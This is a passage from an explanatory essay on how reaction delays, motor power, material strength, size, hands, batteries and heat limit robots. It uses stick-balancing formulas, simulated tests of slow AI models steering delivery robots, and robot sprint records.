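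A reflex in the spinal cord saves time by using a short path, but it works with less information than the brain has about what the animal is trying to do. It can also become unstable. When researchers artificially delayed a leg reflex in stick insects, the leg trembled. Mohamed Thangal and colleagues cite a proposal that the brain keeps such reflexes weak to prevent tremors. The proposal is based on the tremors that animals develop when an injury cuts the connection between the brain and the spinal cord.

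*Mechanical control* explains that thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but fewer of them fit in a nerve of a given size, so the nerve carries less detailed information. Yorie Nakahira and colleagues examined this trade-off in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (2019; final version 2021). People used a steering wheel to follow a winding trail on a screen while bumps pushed them off course. The researchers varied the delay and precision of the steering signal.

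They explain the results with two layers of control. A fast, imprecise layer corrects for the bumps, while a slower, more precise one plans a path round the bends. The errors of the two layers add together, so each layer needs a balance of speed and precision that suits its task. Speed matters more than precision when correcting for a bump, but a bend is visible in advance, so there is time to plan precisely. A mixture of thick and thin nerve fibres can therefore control movement better than fibres of a single size.

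This supports the approach Hirose and colleagues tested, which splits the work between a large, slow model and a small, fast one. In robots, though, the trade-off is in computing rather than wiring, because one cable can carry detailed measurements quickly.

### How much room electronics leaves

A human-sized body falls slowly enough for electronics to balance it easily. The table models the body as a uniform stick 1.8 metres tall, for which p is 2.9 per second. The settling times assume simple feedback and motors strong enough to make full use of it.

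| Total delay | Shortest stick PD control can balance | Minimum amplification of measurement errors, 1.8 m body | Time to settle after a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.007 mm | 1.003 | 7 ms |
| 10 ms | 0.7 mm | 1.03 | 70 ms |
| 100 ms | 7 cm | 1.3 | 0.7 s |
| 300 ms | 66 cm | 2.4 | 2.1 s |
| 500 ms | 1.84 m | 4.2 | Cannot balance a 1.8 m body |

A robot's fast controller, the small program that keeps it balanced, often runs 500 to 1,000 times a second. If the sensors and motor electronics bring the total delay to 10 milliseconds, the delay could in principle grow almost fiftyfold before PD control failed. A real robot needs some of that margin for noisy sensors, loose joints and slipping feet.

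With delays this short, motor strength matters more than reaction time. Mohamed Thangal and Donelan found a similar shift as animals get larger, because the time a body needs to overcome its inertia grows faster with size than its reflex delay does. Suppose a robot has a leg one metre long and can accelerate its foot at twice the acceleration of gravity. In the simple model of the tripping animal, feedback could use the motor's full strength for a 30-degree swing once the delay fell below about 66 milliseconds. Even a perfectly planned swing would take 330 milliseconds, so removing a remaining delay of 10 milliseconds would shorten the whole response by only 3 per cent.

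Faster electronics would still help control processes in which errors grow faster than they do for a falling body. If an error doubles every millisecond, a 10-millisecond delay amplifies measurement errors by a factor of at least 1,024, while a 1-millisecond delay only doubles them.

A large model that takes 0.3 s to respond could in principle keep a 1.8-metre robot upright on its own, but it would have little margin for error and would need about two seconds to steady the robot after a push. The same robot leaning at 5 degrees would fall to 45 degrees in about one second, so the fast controller has to keep handling balance.

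## How much thinking fits before a physical deadline

A fast controller can keep a robot upright while a larger model thinks, but only the larger model can judge whether a child is about to run into the robot's path or which of two cups the user meant. The best models of 2026 often reason step by step before they choose an action, which takes seconds or even minutes.

A purely digital system usually has time to think. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave them long office projects that end in a financial model or a board presentation. Claude Opus 4.8, the highest-scoring model available that June, was also one of the slowest, at about 23 minutes per task. The figures in a spreadsheet don't change while the model works, so thinking longer only adds time and expense.

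A robot's decision can go out of date before the robot acts on it. Suppose that after t seconds of thought a model has a chance q(t) of picking the right action for the scene it saw. Suppose also that events that would make this action wrong happen at random, r times a second on average. The chance that the action is still right when the robot carries it out is

q(t) × e^(−rt)

For a spreadsheet, r is close to zero, so more thought helps as long as q keeps rising. A robot's chance of success peaks when the proportional gain in q from another second of thought equals the proportional loss from changes in the scene during that second. Thinking for longer lowers the chance.

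The gain from extra thought can be small. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), by the group Grid Robotics, cites a robot test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded 72.7 per cent of the time at medium reasoning effort and 74.5 per cent at extra-high effort, which took 2.6 times as long. As a rough illustration, if the same gain applied to a single decision that takes 10 seconds at medium effort, the extra 16 seconds would be worthwhile only when relevant changes to the scene happened less than once every eleven minutes. That may be true of a warehouse shelf at night, but not of a busy pavement. Grid Robotics concludes that models for robots need to become more capable within a fixed deadline, rather than by thinking for longer.

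### From milliseconds to forty seconds

The table compares response times that Grid Robotics collected, and adds how far a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second would travel in each time. A learned movement policy is a neural network that turns camera images into movements for one part of a task, such as grasping.

| System | Time per response or update | Distance a pedestrian walks |
|---|---|---|
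| Fast controllers | 1 to 20 ms | Up to 3 cm |
| Learned movement policies | 5 to 200 ms (200 to 5 times a second) | Up to 28 cm |
| Human hand correcting a slipping grip | About 74 ms | 10 cm |
| Human leg reflexes after a trip | 60 to 140 ms | 8 to 20 cm |
| Astra choosing a move in a simulated city | 7.7 s | 11 m |
| Astra issuing a robot's actions directly | 18.56 s | 26 m |
| Astra planning a simulated robot's walk | 39.86 s | 56 m |

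The Astra figures come from different studies with different tasks, so they do not show how its speed varies with the kind of robot. In the walking study, Astra needed 250 calls, or about 2.8 hours of computing, to produce a 30-second walk. This worked only because the simulator paused during each call. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, Artificial Analysis found that leading models took about 30 minutes to do tasks with a real robot arm that a person completes in 20 seconds. Most of that time went on deliberation.

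Bostrom imagined a mind so fast that a falling teacup would seem to take hours to land. The large models of 2026, by contrast, think slowly relative to physical events. Astra takes 7.7 s to choose a move, long enough for a cup to fall from a counter 17 times.

With this delay, the formula for the shortest stick that simple feedback can balance gives

L = 3gτ²/4 = 0.75 × 9.81 × 7.7² ≈ 440 metres

This is about the height of the Empire State Building, including its antenna. A model this slow cannot directly balance a robot of human height, even by predicting the body's motion, because any controller would have to amplify measurement errors about 3.6 billion times over 7.7 s. An error of one nanometre would grow to 3.6 metres.

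### Thinking in a city that keeps moving

In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how deliberation affects safety when a robot does not have to balance itself. They put eight vision-language models in control of a delivery robot in a simulated city, with 36 routes across five maps. The streets had pedestrians, traffic, loose objects and slippery patches. At each step, the model received camera images and a description of its position and goal, then chose one of 16 actions, such as moving one to four metres, turning, or waiting for up to three seconds.

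In one mode, the simulator paused while the model thought. In the other, the city kept moving. A trip counted as safe only if the robot arrived without a collision, a traffic violation or contact with a hazard. On the most crowded version of the routes, with each model at its normal reasoning effort, the averages were:

| Result | World paused during thought | World running during thought |
|---|---|---|
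| Trips completed | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Trips completed safely | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per trip | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| Collisions during thought | 0 | 34.31 |
| Collisions while acting | 3.31 | 6.38 |

A test that recorded only arrivals would have missed the collisions. In the running city, about 84 per cent of them happened while the models were thinking. The models made around 60 decisions per trip and took an average of 19 s over each, so the robot spent about 19 minutes per trip waiting among moving people. Collisions while acting also nearly doubled, as would be expected if the models were choosing actions for scenes that had since changed.

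Slower models generally had more collisions. Across all three levels of crowding, differences in response time accounted for 78 per cent of the variation between models, and response time multiplied by the number of decisions accounted for 93 per cent. These are correlations across only eight models, so they don't prove that delay caused the collisions. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, had fewer collisions than its speed would suggest. It took 26 s per decision, but it made long moves and so needed few decisions. It had about as many collisions as Astra, which was four times faster.

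Xu and colleagues then raised each model's reasoning effort from its normal setting to its highest. Collisions increased from 40.7 to 62.0 per trip, and no trip was safe. Collisions while acting fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9, so the extra thought may have improved the actions a little, but collisions during thought rose from 34.3 to 56.1. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Model | Lowest effort | Middle effort | Highest effort |
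|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.8 s, 25.3 collisions | 5.8 s, 18.9 collisions | 51.9 s, 64.9 collisions |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.4 s, 20.0 collisions | 7.7 s, 29.8 collisions | 14.6 s, 51.8 collisions |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.4 s, 18.6 collisions | 12.6 s, 33.0 collisions | 36.7 s, 81.2 collisions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.2 s, 36.8 collisions | 9.3 s, 28.2 collisions | 13.0 s, 31.5 collisions |

Fable had the fewest collisions when it did a moderate amount of thinking, as the formula for q(t) predicts. At its highest effort, it made 11 per cent more progress along the route per decision than at middle effort, but each decision took nine times as long. Sol was the only model that had fewer collisions at its highest effort than at its normal setting, which for Sol is the lowest. Its response time hardly changed between the two, so it gained from better decisions without much extra delay.

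### What the collision counts leave open

The models received different instructions in the two modes, so comparing the modes does not isolate the effect of delay. In the running city, the prompt included a warning that long reasoning and long moves increased the risk. The share of four-metre moves fell from 32.7 to 15.2 per cent, and shorter moves meant more decisions and more time spent thinking. The warning may therefore have contributed to the collisions. The comparison of effort levels does not have this problem, because the prompt stayed the same.

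The number of collisions is also hard to interpret. One pedestrian who stays in contact with the robot can add several to the count, so 40 collisions could involve far fewer than 40 people. The pedestrians follow scripts, and real ones would probably walk round a robot that was standing still. Four out of five trips were unsafe even when the world paused, so delay was not the models' only weakness. The robot also lacked a fast controller to move it aside during a decision, which most practical designs would have.

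There is still good evidence that a test that pauses the world while a slow model thinks can make the model look much safer than it is. The effect was smaller in another simulated test, Embodied First Exam. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that Astra solved 23 of that test's 54 moving-world tasks when the simulator waited and 17 when it did not.

Xu and colleagues also showed that a model can learn to cope with a delay. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with offline reinforcement learning, meaning that it learned from recorded trips. Some trips came from a planning program that was given the exact positions and speeds of pedestrians, and others came from an earlier version of the trained model. The training rewarded progress and penalised collisions, including those that happened while the model was thinking. Every version of the model had a fixed delay of 3 seconds, so none could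 improve by answering faster.

On 16 new routes, each run twice, the untrained model had 17.8 collisions per 100 metres of progress and completed 25 per cent of its trips. A version trained only to copy the planning program had 6.7 collisions and completed 87.5 per cent. Reinforcement learning on both sets of trips cut collisions to 2.0 and left the completion rate unchanged. The trained model had learned to choose actions that would still be reasonable three seconds later. But these were the least crowded streets, and many larger models have delays much longer than 3 seconds. Training may not make up for a delay of 20 or 40 seconds.

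### Acting while the large model thinks

Most designs, like that of the robot Hirose and colleagues tested, split the work into layers so that the robot does not have to wait for the large model. Suppose someone asks a robot to bring the blue cup. The large model works out the goal and calls a skill, such as grasping the cup. A learned movement policy carries out the skill, using new camera images to guide the arm several times a second or more. The fast controller turns these movements into motor commands and limits their force. When the skill ends, the large model checks a new image to see whether the cup is in the hand, then chooses the next step.

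The large model can also compensate for its delay by issuing commands that stay valid for longer. An instruction to put the cup on the shelf still works if the shelf has moved two centimetres, but a list of joint angles may not.

Companies already build robots this way. Epoch AI reports that Figure, which makes humanoid robots, uses OpenAI's models to understand tasks and follow plans, and that Elon Musk has described a similar role for the model Grok in Tesla's Optimus robots. The Decoder describes a design proposed with CaP-X, a set of tools for testing models that control robots by writing code. In this design, the code-writing model handles the logic of the task and recovery from errors, and learned policies handle fine movements.

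Layering works as long as the fast layers can produce a suitable response. If they encounter something unfamiliar, they can stop the robot and wait for the large model. Stopping is safe for a robot wiping a table, but not for a lorry on a motorway or a humanoid halfway down a flight of stairs. In those cases, the fast layers must interpret the situation well enough to find a safe response without the large model.

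**Planning during a movement.** A learned movement policy often produces a chunk, a short series of movements, from one camera image. If the robot starts computing the next chunk only after finishing the current one, it pauses between them. Real-time chunking, which Kevin Black and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the pause by computing the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. The robot will make a few more movements from the current chunk before the new one is ready, so the method keeps those movements fixed and generates the rest of the new chunk to follow smoothly from them.

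The policy π0.5, a successor to π0, produces 50 movements a second. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* quotes a computing time of about 47 milliseconds, so if the robot keeps moving while the policy computes, it has to commit to only three movements in advance. At the same rate, a model that took 7.7 seconds would require it to commit to 385. Overlapping computation with movement doesn't make the robot respond to a surprise any faster. If something happens just after the camera takes an image, the policy has to finish its current computation and then run again, which takes up to 94 milliseconds for π0.5 and more than 15 seconds for the slower model.

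A large model can save time by reasoning about the next step while the robot is still executing a skill. In one system that Grid Robotics describes, five tasks took 5 to 74 per cent less time with this overlap. Swapping two T-shaped blocks, for example, took 12.5 minutes instead of 34.7. The researchers ran each task only once and do not attribute all of the time saved to the overlap.

**Interrupting the large model.** A robot that acts on an old plan needs a way to abandon it. In Grid Robotics' design, a separate monitor watches the user, the robot and its surroundings at a high rate. It can stop the robot immediately under fixed safety rules, and it interrupts the large model if the task may have changed. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 2 already drops its current reasoning and pending commands when the user speaks.

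Cancelling a robot's movement takes longer than cancelling the model's reasoning. The skill has to accept the cancellation, and the arm then has to slow down and reach a stable position. If the large model sends a new command before the arm is stable, the two movements can conflict. The robot also has to check what it has already done. For example, if a command to pour tea times out, the tea may already be in the cup, and repeating the command would make the cup overflow.

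A large model can also do its slow thinking before it faces a deadline, by writing, testing and storing programs that the robot can later run without consulting the model. Anthropic compared how quickly people and its model Claude Opus 4.7 could program a robot dog. On four tasks, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds in total, while a human team using Claude took 181 minutes and a team without it took 361. The test measured programming speed rather than reaction time, but it shows that a model too slow to control a robot directly can still very quickly write programs that do. These programs help only in situations that the model anticipated or tested.

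### Robots that play table tennis

Trained machines can meet deadlines as short as those in table tennis. The table is 2.74 metres long, so a ball travelling at 10 metres a second crosses it in 0.27 s. The ball could cross 28 times during one of Astra's 7.7 s decisions.

*Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) describes Ace, a robot with eight powered joints that has beaten several professionals. Ace can make a full swing every 0.8 s and move the centre of its racket at 22 metres a second. To prepare the control policy for the machine's delays, the team modelled how each joint responds to commands and built these models into the simulator. They then trained the policy by reinforcement learning, in which it tried many actions and received rewards for good results.

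Humanoid robots have also learned to rally. In *HITTER* (2025), a planning program predicts the ball's path, and a learned controller moves the whole body to hit it. The robot reacted in less than a second and sustained rallies of up to 106 shots with human opponents. This is weaker evidence than Ace's victories, because a long rally does not require defeating an opponent and the system relied on motion-capture equipment that ordinary homes lack.

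These players use layers too. *Diff-Muscle* (2026) describes an earlier Google DeepMind robot that reached human-level play with a high-level controller choosing among several trained strokes. *From Hitter to Player* (2026) also separates strategy from stroke execution in a humanoid player. The strategic layer can work more slowly because a weakness in an opponent's backhand lasts for many shots.

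Reinforcement learning moves much of the thinking to before the match. The policy is trained on a very large number of balls, so during play it only has to compute a response to each ball as it comes. This works well in table tennis because the table, ball and rules never change. A household robot faces more varied events and cannot train for all of them, so some will still need deliberation. Table tennis robots show that electronics, motors and learned control can meet sub-second deadlines when the task is familiar.

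### How much of the delay engineers could remove

Most of the delay in large models is a limit of present technology. For each decision, Xu and colleagues asked the models for an action and one sentence of at most 30 words, roughly 60 tokens in total. Delays between present chips cap a model with 100 blocks of layers at 550 tokens a second, so it could in principle write that answer in about 0.1 s. Much of the remaining delay can come from reading the images, reasoning before the answer, and running below the cap. The measured times also include the online services through which the researchers reached the models.

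Decision time depends heavily on how much a model reasons. Fable took 2.8 s per decision at its lowest effort and 51.9 s at its highest, an 18-fold difference. Smaller models can also save time. Grid Robotics lists several open models for the planning layer with between 2 and 30 billion weights, some of which can run on a robot's own computer, and notes that a model trained for this role may decide about once a second. At the memory limit of the Jetson Thor, a model with 8 billion weights could write a 60-token answer in 0.9 s. Saving time in these ways sacrifices some understanding, and the evidence does not show how much a robot can lose before its decisions get worse.

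At 550 tokens a second, a model generates about 4,200 tokens in 7.7 s. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider a tenfold reduction in chip delays possible, which would cut the time for the same number of tokens to 0.77 s. That is still too slow to balance a human-sized robot by simple feedback, but fast enough for many decisions about where to go or what to pick up.

Better hardware may not make the most capable models respond sooner, because developers can use the extra speed for longer reasoning. This is often a good choice for office work, as the results for Opus 4.8 suggest. But a robot needs a model that stops reasoning in time to act, which depends on training and design as well as chips. Most likely, the decisions a model can make within one second will keep improving, while the best possible decisions will still take longer.

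If a decision leads to the 0.33 s leg swing from the earlier example, cutting the decision from 7.7 s to 0.1 s would shorten the whole response from about 8 s to 0.43 s, most of which would be the leg swing.

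## Force, speed, size and endurance of the body

However quickly a controller decides, a leg or a hand needs time to get up to speed and stop again. To move a mass a distance d in the shortest time, a motor pushes at full force for the first half of the distance and brakes at full force for the second. If the force gives the mass an acceleration a, each half takes a time t/2, so d/2 = ½a(t/2)². This gives the formula used earlier for the hand that reaches for a falling cup:

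t = 2√(d/a)

Halving the time therefore takes four times the force. The mass moves fastest at the midpoint, at a speed of 2d/t, and the power it needs there is force times speed:

peak power = ma × 2d/t = 8md²/t³

The table applies this to a one-kilogram hand that moves half a metre.

| Time for the movement | Peak speed | Acceleration, in multiples of gravity | Peak power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 5 m/s | 5 | 250 W |
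| 0.1 s | 10 m/s | 20 | 2 kW |
| 0.02 s | 50 m/s | 510 | 250 kW |
| 0.002 s | 500 m/s | 51,000 | 250 MW |

For a hand to move ten times faster, to match a mind that thinks ten times faster, it needs a thousand times the power, because power grows as 1/t³, where t is the time the movement takes. Applying the most force at the start and less as the hand gains speed lowers the peak power, in the ideal case from 250 watts to 70 for the slowest movement, but the power still grows at the same rate. This is a hard limit for a given mass and distance, although a designer can make the hand lighter or place the work closer to it. Springs can also supply some of the power. A spring that stops a swinging leg and swings it back returns most of the energy, which helps in running but is less useful for reaching to a different place each time.

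Motor weight currently limits how fast a robot can move. *Compliant actuators that mimic biological muscle performance* (2023) compares compact robot actuators that contain springs and deliver roughly 100 watts per kilogram. At that rate, the 0.2-second movement needs 2.5 kilograms of actuators and the 0.02-second movement needs 2.5 tonnes. Motors can exceed their normal power in short bursts, so a real machine could be lighter, but not a thousand times lighter.

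The object in the hand must also withstand the movement. At an acceleration of 510 times gravity, a one-kilogram load pulls on the grip as hard as half a tonne at rest. Halfway through the movement, the load has 1,250 joules of kinetic energy, more than twice that of a typical pistol bullet, so a robot working near people would have to move more slowly than its motors allow.

### When the arm itself breaks

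With unlimited power, the strength of the arm would set the limit. Suppose a uniform arm swings about the shoulder and its tip moves at speed v. The material near the shoulder has to hold everything further out on its circular path, which puts it under a stress of ½ρv², where ρ is the density. The arm breaks when this stress reaches the strength σ of the material, so the highest speed of the tip is

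v = √(2σ/ρ)

The tip speed at which a swinging arm would break does not depend on the arm's length. It is about 500 metres a second for a good steel arm and about 1,600 for a carbon-fibre one. The racket of the table tennis robot Ace moves at 22 metres a second, so present arms are well below the limit set by material strength.

The strength of chemical bonds sets a much higher, hard limit on arm speed. A flawless arm of graphene, a sheet of carbon atoms and one of the strongest materials known, would break when its hand reached about 11 kilometres a second. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would need its hand to make the 0.2-second reach in 20 microseconds, with a peak speed of 50 kilometres a second. Tapering the arm would help, but even in graphene the cross-section at the shoulder would have to be about three billion times that at the hand, so no practical arm of human size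 could keep up.

### Why small limbs are quick

A short arm can reach the same speed as a long one before breaking, but it has less distance to cover, so its minimum movement time is proportional to its length L. Movement time also scales with L when the limit is muscles or motors that pull with a fixed force per unit of cross-section. Their force scales as L² and the limb's mass as L³, so the acceleration a scales as 1/L. The distance d scales as L, so the movement time, 2√(d/a), also scales as L.

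A limb also has a natural period, the time it takes to swing or vibrate back and forth once when nothing drives it. If stiffness pulls the limb back, the period is proportional to its length L, because vibrations cross the limb at a speed that depends only on the material. If gravity pulls it back, as in a leg that swings freely while walking, the period is proportional to √L.

Oke, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Allometric Scaling Laws for Bipedal Robots*, tested the rule for gravity. They simulated two simple walking robots, originally built with legs of 2.5 and 15 centimetres, at leg lengths from 2 centimetres to 1.2 metres. In both designs, walking speed grew roughly as the square root of leg length, whether mass grew as the square or the cube of leg length. A robot with legs a quarter as long therefore walks at about half the speed but takes about twice as many steps a second.

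A third rule applies to motors with a fixed power per kilogram. Peak power per kilogram is 8d²/t³, so for it to stay the same as d shrinks with L, t has to shrink as L^(2/3). The table applies each rule to a body 1.8 metres tall.

| What limits the limb | Movement time grows as | Speed-up if the body is 1,000 times smaller | Height at which the body moves 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength, stiffness or force per unit of cross-section | L | 1,000 | 1.8 mm |
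| Motor power per kilogram | L^(2/3) | 100 | 0.06 mm |
| Gravity | √L | 32 | 0.002 mm |

### A body a millimetre tall

Hanson uses the first of these rules to work out what bodies very fast minds would have. In a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that a brain's reaction time should roughly match the shortest natural period of the body it controls. The small movable parts of a human body have periods of a fraction of a second, and human reaction times are similar. Reacting faster would sometimes help, he writes, but would take too many resources. A smaller body has shorter periods and so suits a faster brain. In *The Age of Em*, he concludes that a mind running at 1,000 times human speed suits a body about a millimetre tall.

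A commenter on Overcoming Bias objected that the forecast assumes a small, fast body is always more practical than a faster body of normal size. One reply was that the link between speed and size is simple, general and based on "very basic physics".

A full-sized hand that moved 1,000 times faster would reach 5 kilometres a second, three times the speed at which a carbon-fibre arm breaks, and would need 250 gigawatts. A body 1,000 times smaller in length could make its movements 1,000 times faster, but only if its tiny motors delivered 1,000 times as much power per kilogram as large ones. Cooling would not prevent this, since the smaller body would also have 1,000 times as much surface per kilogram. But nobody has built such motors, and with ordinary power per kilogram the small body would be only 100 times faster.

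A tiny body is also weaker. If a person can lift 50 kilograms, a copy one-thousandth as tall could lift 50 milligrams, or about two grains of rice. That is 700 times its own weight, but lifting a teacup would take 5,000 such bodies. Stored energy shrinks even faster than strength. If a full-sized body's battery lasts four hours, the small body's would last about 14 seconds, although a mind running 1,000 times faster would experience that as four hours.

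Hanson notes that gravity would seem weaker and winds stronger to a body this small. A draught of one metre a second would push on it with a force about equal to its weight. If it got wet around the waist, surface tension could hold it with nearly 100 times its weight, but it could still pull free because it can lift with about eight times that force. Putting down a speck of dust might be harder than picking it up, since light objects tend to stick to whatever touches them.

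The tiny body could not walk at full speed unless adhesion held its feet to the floor. A walker's feet leave the ground when its speed exceeds about √(gL), where L is leg length. This limit is about 3 metres a second for a person and 9 centimetres a second for the tiny body. If the tiny body took steps 1,000 times as often as a person, it would travel at ordinary human walking speed, about 15 times its limit.

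The tiny body also could not hold its own mind. A mind with 1,000 times the computing power of a human brain would give off about 33 milliwatts of heat even near Landauer's limit, enough to heat a body of this size to well over 100 °C in still air. Unless reversible computing becomes practical, the mind would have to be housed nearby and control the body by radio, well within the 15 kilometres Hanson allows for comfortable meetings.

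Small robots already lack room for some parts. Zippy, the smaller of Oke and colleagues' two walking robots, could not fit the sensor that the larger one used to control its leg position, so its designers used mechanical stops and switched the motor fully one way or the other. Oke and colleagues also surveyed existing two-legged robots and found that mass grows only as about the square of leg length, which makes small ones heavy for their size. They suggest this is partly because small parts are hard to make.

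A millimetre-tall body could therefore be a good choice for fast work on very small things, such as assembling microscopic parts, but it offers little help with lifting a sofa. A swarm of tiny bodies would need the same total power as one large robot to lift it in the same time, because the power required depends only on the mass, the distance and the time.

### Robots that outrun people

In August 2026, robots at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing ran the 100 metres faster than any human has. One finished in 8.86 seconds, and the winner of the next day's final took 8.64, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). The winning time a year earlier was 21.5 seconds, according to the Beijing government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing*. The table combines results from the Games, listed in Live Science's *Faster than Usain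 Bolt?* (2026), with a half-marathon held in Beijing in April 2026, reported in Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026).

| Distance | Fastest robot | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 2 min 21.6 s | 3 min 26 s |
| Half-marathon | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

The winning robots' average speed fell by 8 per cent between the 100-metre and 1,500-metre races, from 11.6 to 10.6 metres a second. The average speed of the human records falls by 30 per cent between the same distances, because motors do not tire in the space of two minutes as muscles do.

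To reach this speed, the sprinters' builders removed the hands, the wrists and several other joints, and moved weight from the ends of the limbs closer to the body, according to Scott Walter, who analyses robots for the investment fund RoboStrategy and was quoted in Live Science. Moving the weight helps because, by the formula for peak power, the power needed to swing a mass grows with the square of the distance it moves, so a kilogram at the foot takes far more power to swing than a kilogram at the hip.

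AP reports that several of the robots, including the champion, could not stop after the finish and ran into a padded barrier. Sparks flew, staff sprayed fallen robots with fire extinguishers, and almost all the robots left on stretchers. Dennis Hong, a robotics professor quoted in ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026), says a more meaningful test is whether robots can stop safely, notice obstacles and recover from mistakes.

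Grip limits both starting and stopping, whatever the motors can do. A foot cannot push a body along flat ground with more than its weight times the coefficient of friction, which is about 1 for good rubber on a dry track. With that grip, a runner cannot accelerate faster than gravity would, so 100 metres from a standing start takes at least

√(2 × 100/9.81) ≈ 4.5 s

Stopping from 11.6 metres a second takes at least 1.2 seconds and about 7 metres. Spikes, suction or a downward fan could reduce both, but faster thinking would not.

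Some animals' legs still outperform robot legs. *On Neuromechanical Approaches for the Study of Biological Grasp and Manipulation* (2017) listed muscle's power for its weight, efficiency and ability to repair itself among the qualities that engineers could not match. But *Characterization and Thermal Management of a DC Motor-Driven Resonant Actuator* (2020) found that robot actuators had on average 340 per cent more power per kilogram than muscle. According to that paper, the comparison is misleading because muscle also stores energy and does some of the work that electronics do in a robot, while the robot figures leave out gears and steering motors. The robot figures are also peaks, which a motor can sustain only until it overheats.

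According to *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026), robot motors now exceed muscle in power per kilogram and peak torque, but four-legged robots still run much slower than animals. The paper attributes part of the gap to small errors in estimating the robot's motion and the timing of each footfall, which build up quickly at high speed. This is a limit of current technology, since animals of the same size run faster.

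### Hands

A human hand has about two dozen ways of moving and roughly 17,000 touch sensors, according to Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI. Some robot hands have more joints than that, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a single fingertip. But none of those sensors withstands heavy use, and no robot hand combines a human hand's flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability.

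The way motors scale helps explain why robots mastered running before handling objects. Oke and colleagues cite measurements in which a motor's torque grows as the third to fifth power of its size, so a motor half as wide gives only 1/8 to 1/32 of the torque. A leg has room for large motors. A finger does not, yet it still has to lift everyday objects such as cups. Many of the muscles that move human fingers sit in the forearm and pull on tendons. Tesla's 2022 robot hand also used cables, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026).

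Gears can make up for a weak motor. A gearbox with a ratio of N multiplies the torque by N, but it also divides the speed by N and multiplies the motor's inertia, as measured at the joint, by N². At a ratio of 100 to 1, the inertia is multiplied by 10,000. A finger with such a gearbox barely yields when it bumps into something, and the motor's current is a poor measure of how hard the finger is pressing. Designers of robot legs often avoid this by using a large motor and a low ratio. One of the Cheetah robots from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used a ratio of 5.8 to 1, which multiplies the motor's inertia by only about 34.

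Robot hands are slow and unreliable at everyday tasks. In 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson set robots 15 household tasks, such as peeling an orange and turning a sock inside out. The company Physical Intelligence demonstrated 10 of them within four months. Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that the company's robot succeeded only 52 per cent of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task.

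The hardware cannot explain all of this, because the same hands could do the job when a person controlled them. The researchers trained the robot by guiding it through each task by remote control, and they recorded 176 successful attempts with the sock. Better control would therefore improve present hands considerably, though perhaps not for tasks that depend on fine touch. The human hand shows that physics allows a much better hand, so the weakness of robot hands is a present limit.

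### Batteries, fat and petrol

Animals and engines carry far more energy per kilogram than battery-powered robots do, partly because they burn their fuel with oxygen from the air, while an ordinary battery contains all of its reactants. Electric motors make up some of the difference because they waste less energy than muscles and engines.

| Energy store | Energy per kilogram | Share that becomes movement | Useful work per kilogram |
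|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium-ion battery | 0.25 kWh | 85% | 0.2 kWh |
| Body fat | 10 kWh | 25% | 2.5 kWh |
| Petrol in a small engine | 12 kWh | 25% | 3 kWh |

By these rough figures, a kilogram of fat or petrol yields more than ten times as much work as a kilogram of battery.

A robot with a 2 kWh battery that draws 500 watts on average runs for 2,000/500 = 4 hours. The battery weighs about 8 kilograms. To run for a full day, the robot would need 48 kilograms of battery, and carrying the extra weight would use more power. If a 60-kilogram robot needs 500 watts and the power grows in proportion to its weight, it could not run for more than 30 hours at any weight, even if it were made entirely of battery.

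Modern Robotics & A.I. gives makers' running times of 90 minutes to five hours for the humanoid robots of 2026. Figure 03 has the longest. Its maker says the 2.3 kWh battery lasts five hours at peak performance, which implies an average power of 460 watts. The robot charges at 2 kilowatts, so a full charge takes at least 69 minutes and the robot can work for at most about four-fifths of the day.

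Independent measurements are harder to find. The half-marathon winner ran for 50 minutes, but Xinhua does not report whether it changed batteries during the race. It was also working much harder than a robot that stacks shelves.

The energy of chemical bonds sets a hard limit on how much energy any chemical fuel or battery can hold. Hydrogen releases the most energy per kilogram when it burns in air, about 33 kWh. That is about 130 times as much as a present-day battery holds per kilogram, not counting the weight of the hydrogen tank. Nuclear fuel holds millions of times more, but the shielding would be too heavy for a human-sized body.

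Short running times matter less where a robot can get more power. According to Second Thoughts, they are unlikely to hold robots back much, because owners can swap batteries, build chargers into the floor or run a cable to a larger battery on wheels. This seems right for a factory or a home, but a robot on a mountain or in a collapsed building can work only until its battery runs out, unless someone brings it another.

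### Heat and drift

A motor's torque is proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. Doubling the torque therefore quadruples the heat. A robot holding a heavy box motionless does no mechanical work on it, but its motors keep heating up. Copper's resistance also rises by about 4 per cent for every 10°C, so a hot motor wastes more energy than a cool one at the same torque.

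According to *Second Thoughts*, overheating is a serious obstacle to continuous work because a human-sized robot gives off about twice as much heat as a person, not counting the heat from its computer, and lacks the body's way of getting rid of it. Over several hours, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, the motors warm up and the battery voltage drops under load, so the same command produces a weaker or later movement. Motor electronics reduce the current near their temperature limit, and some actuators switch off until someone restarts them.

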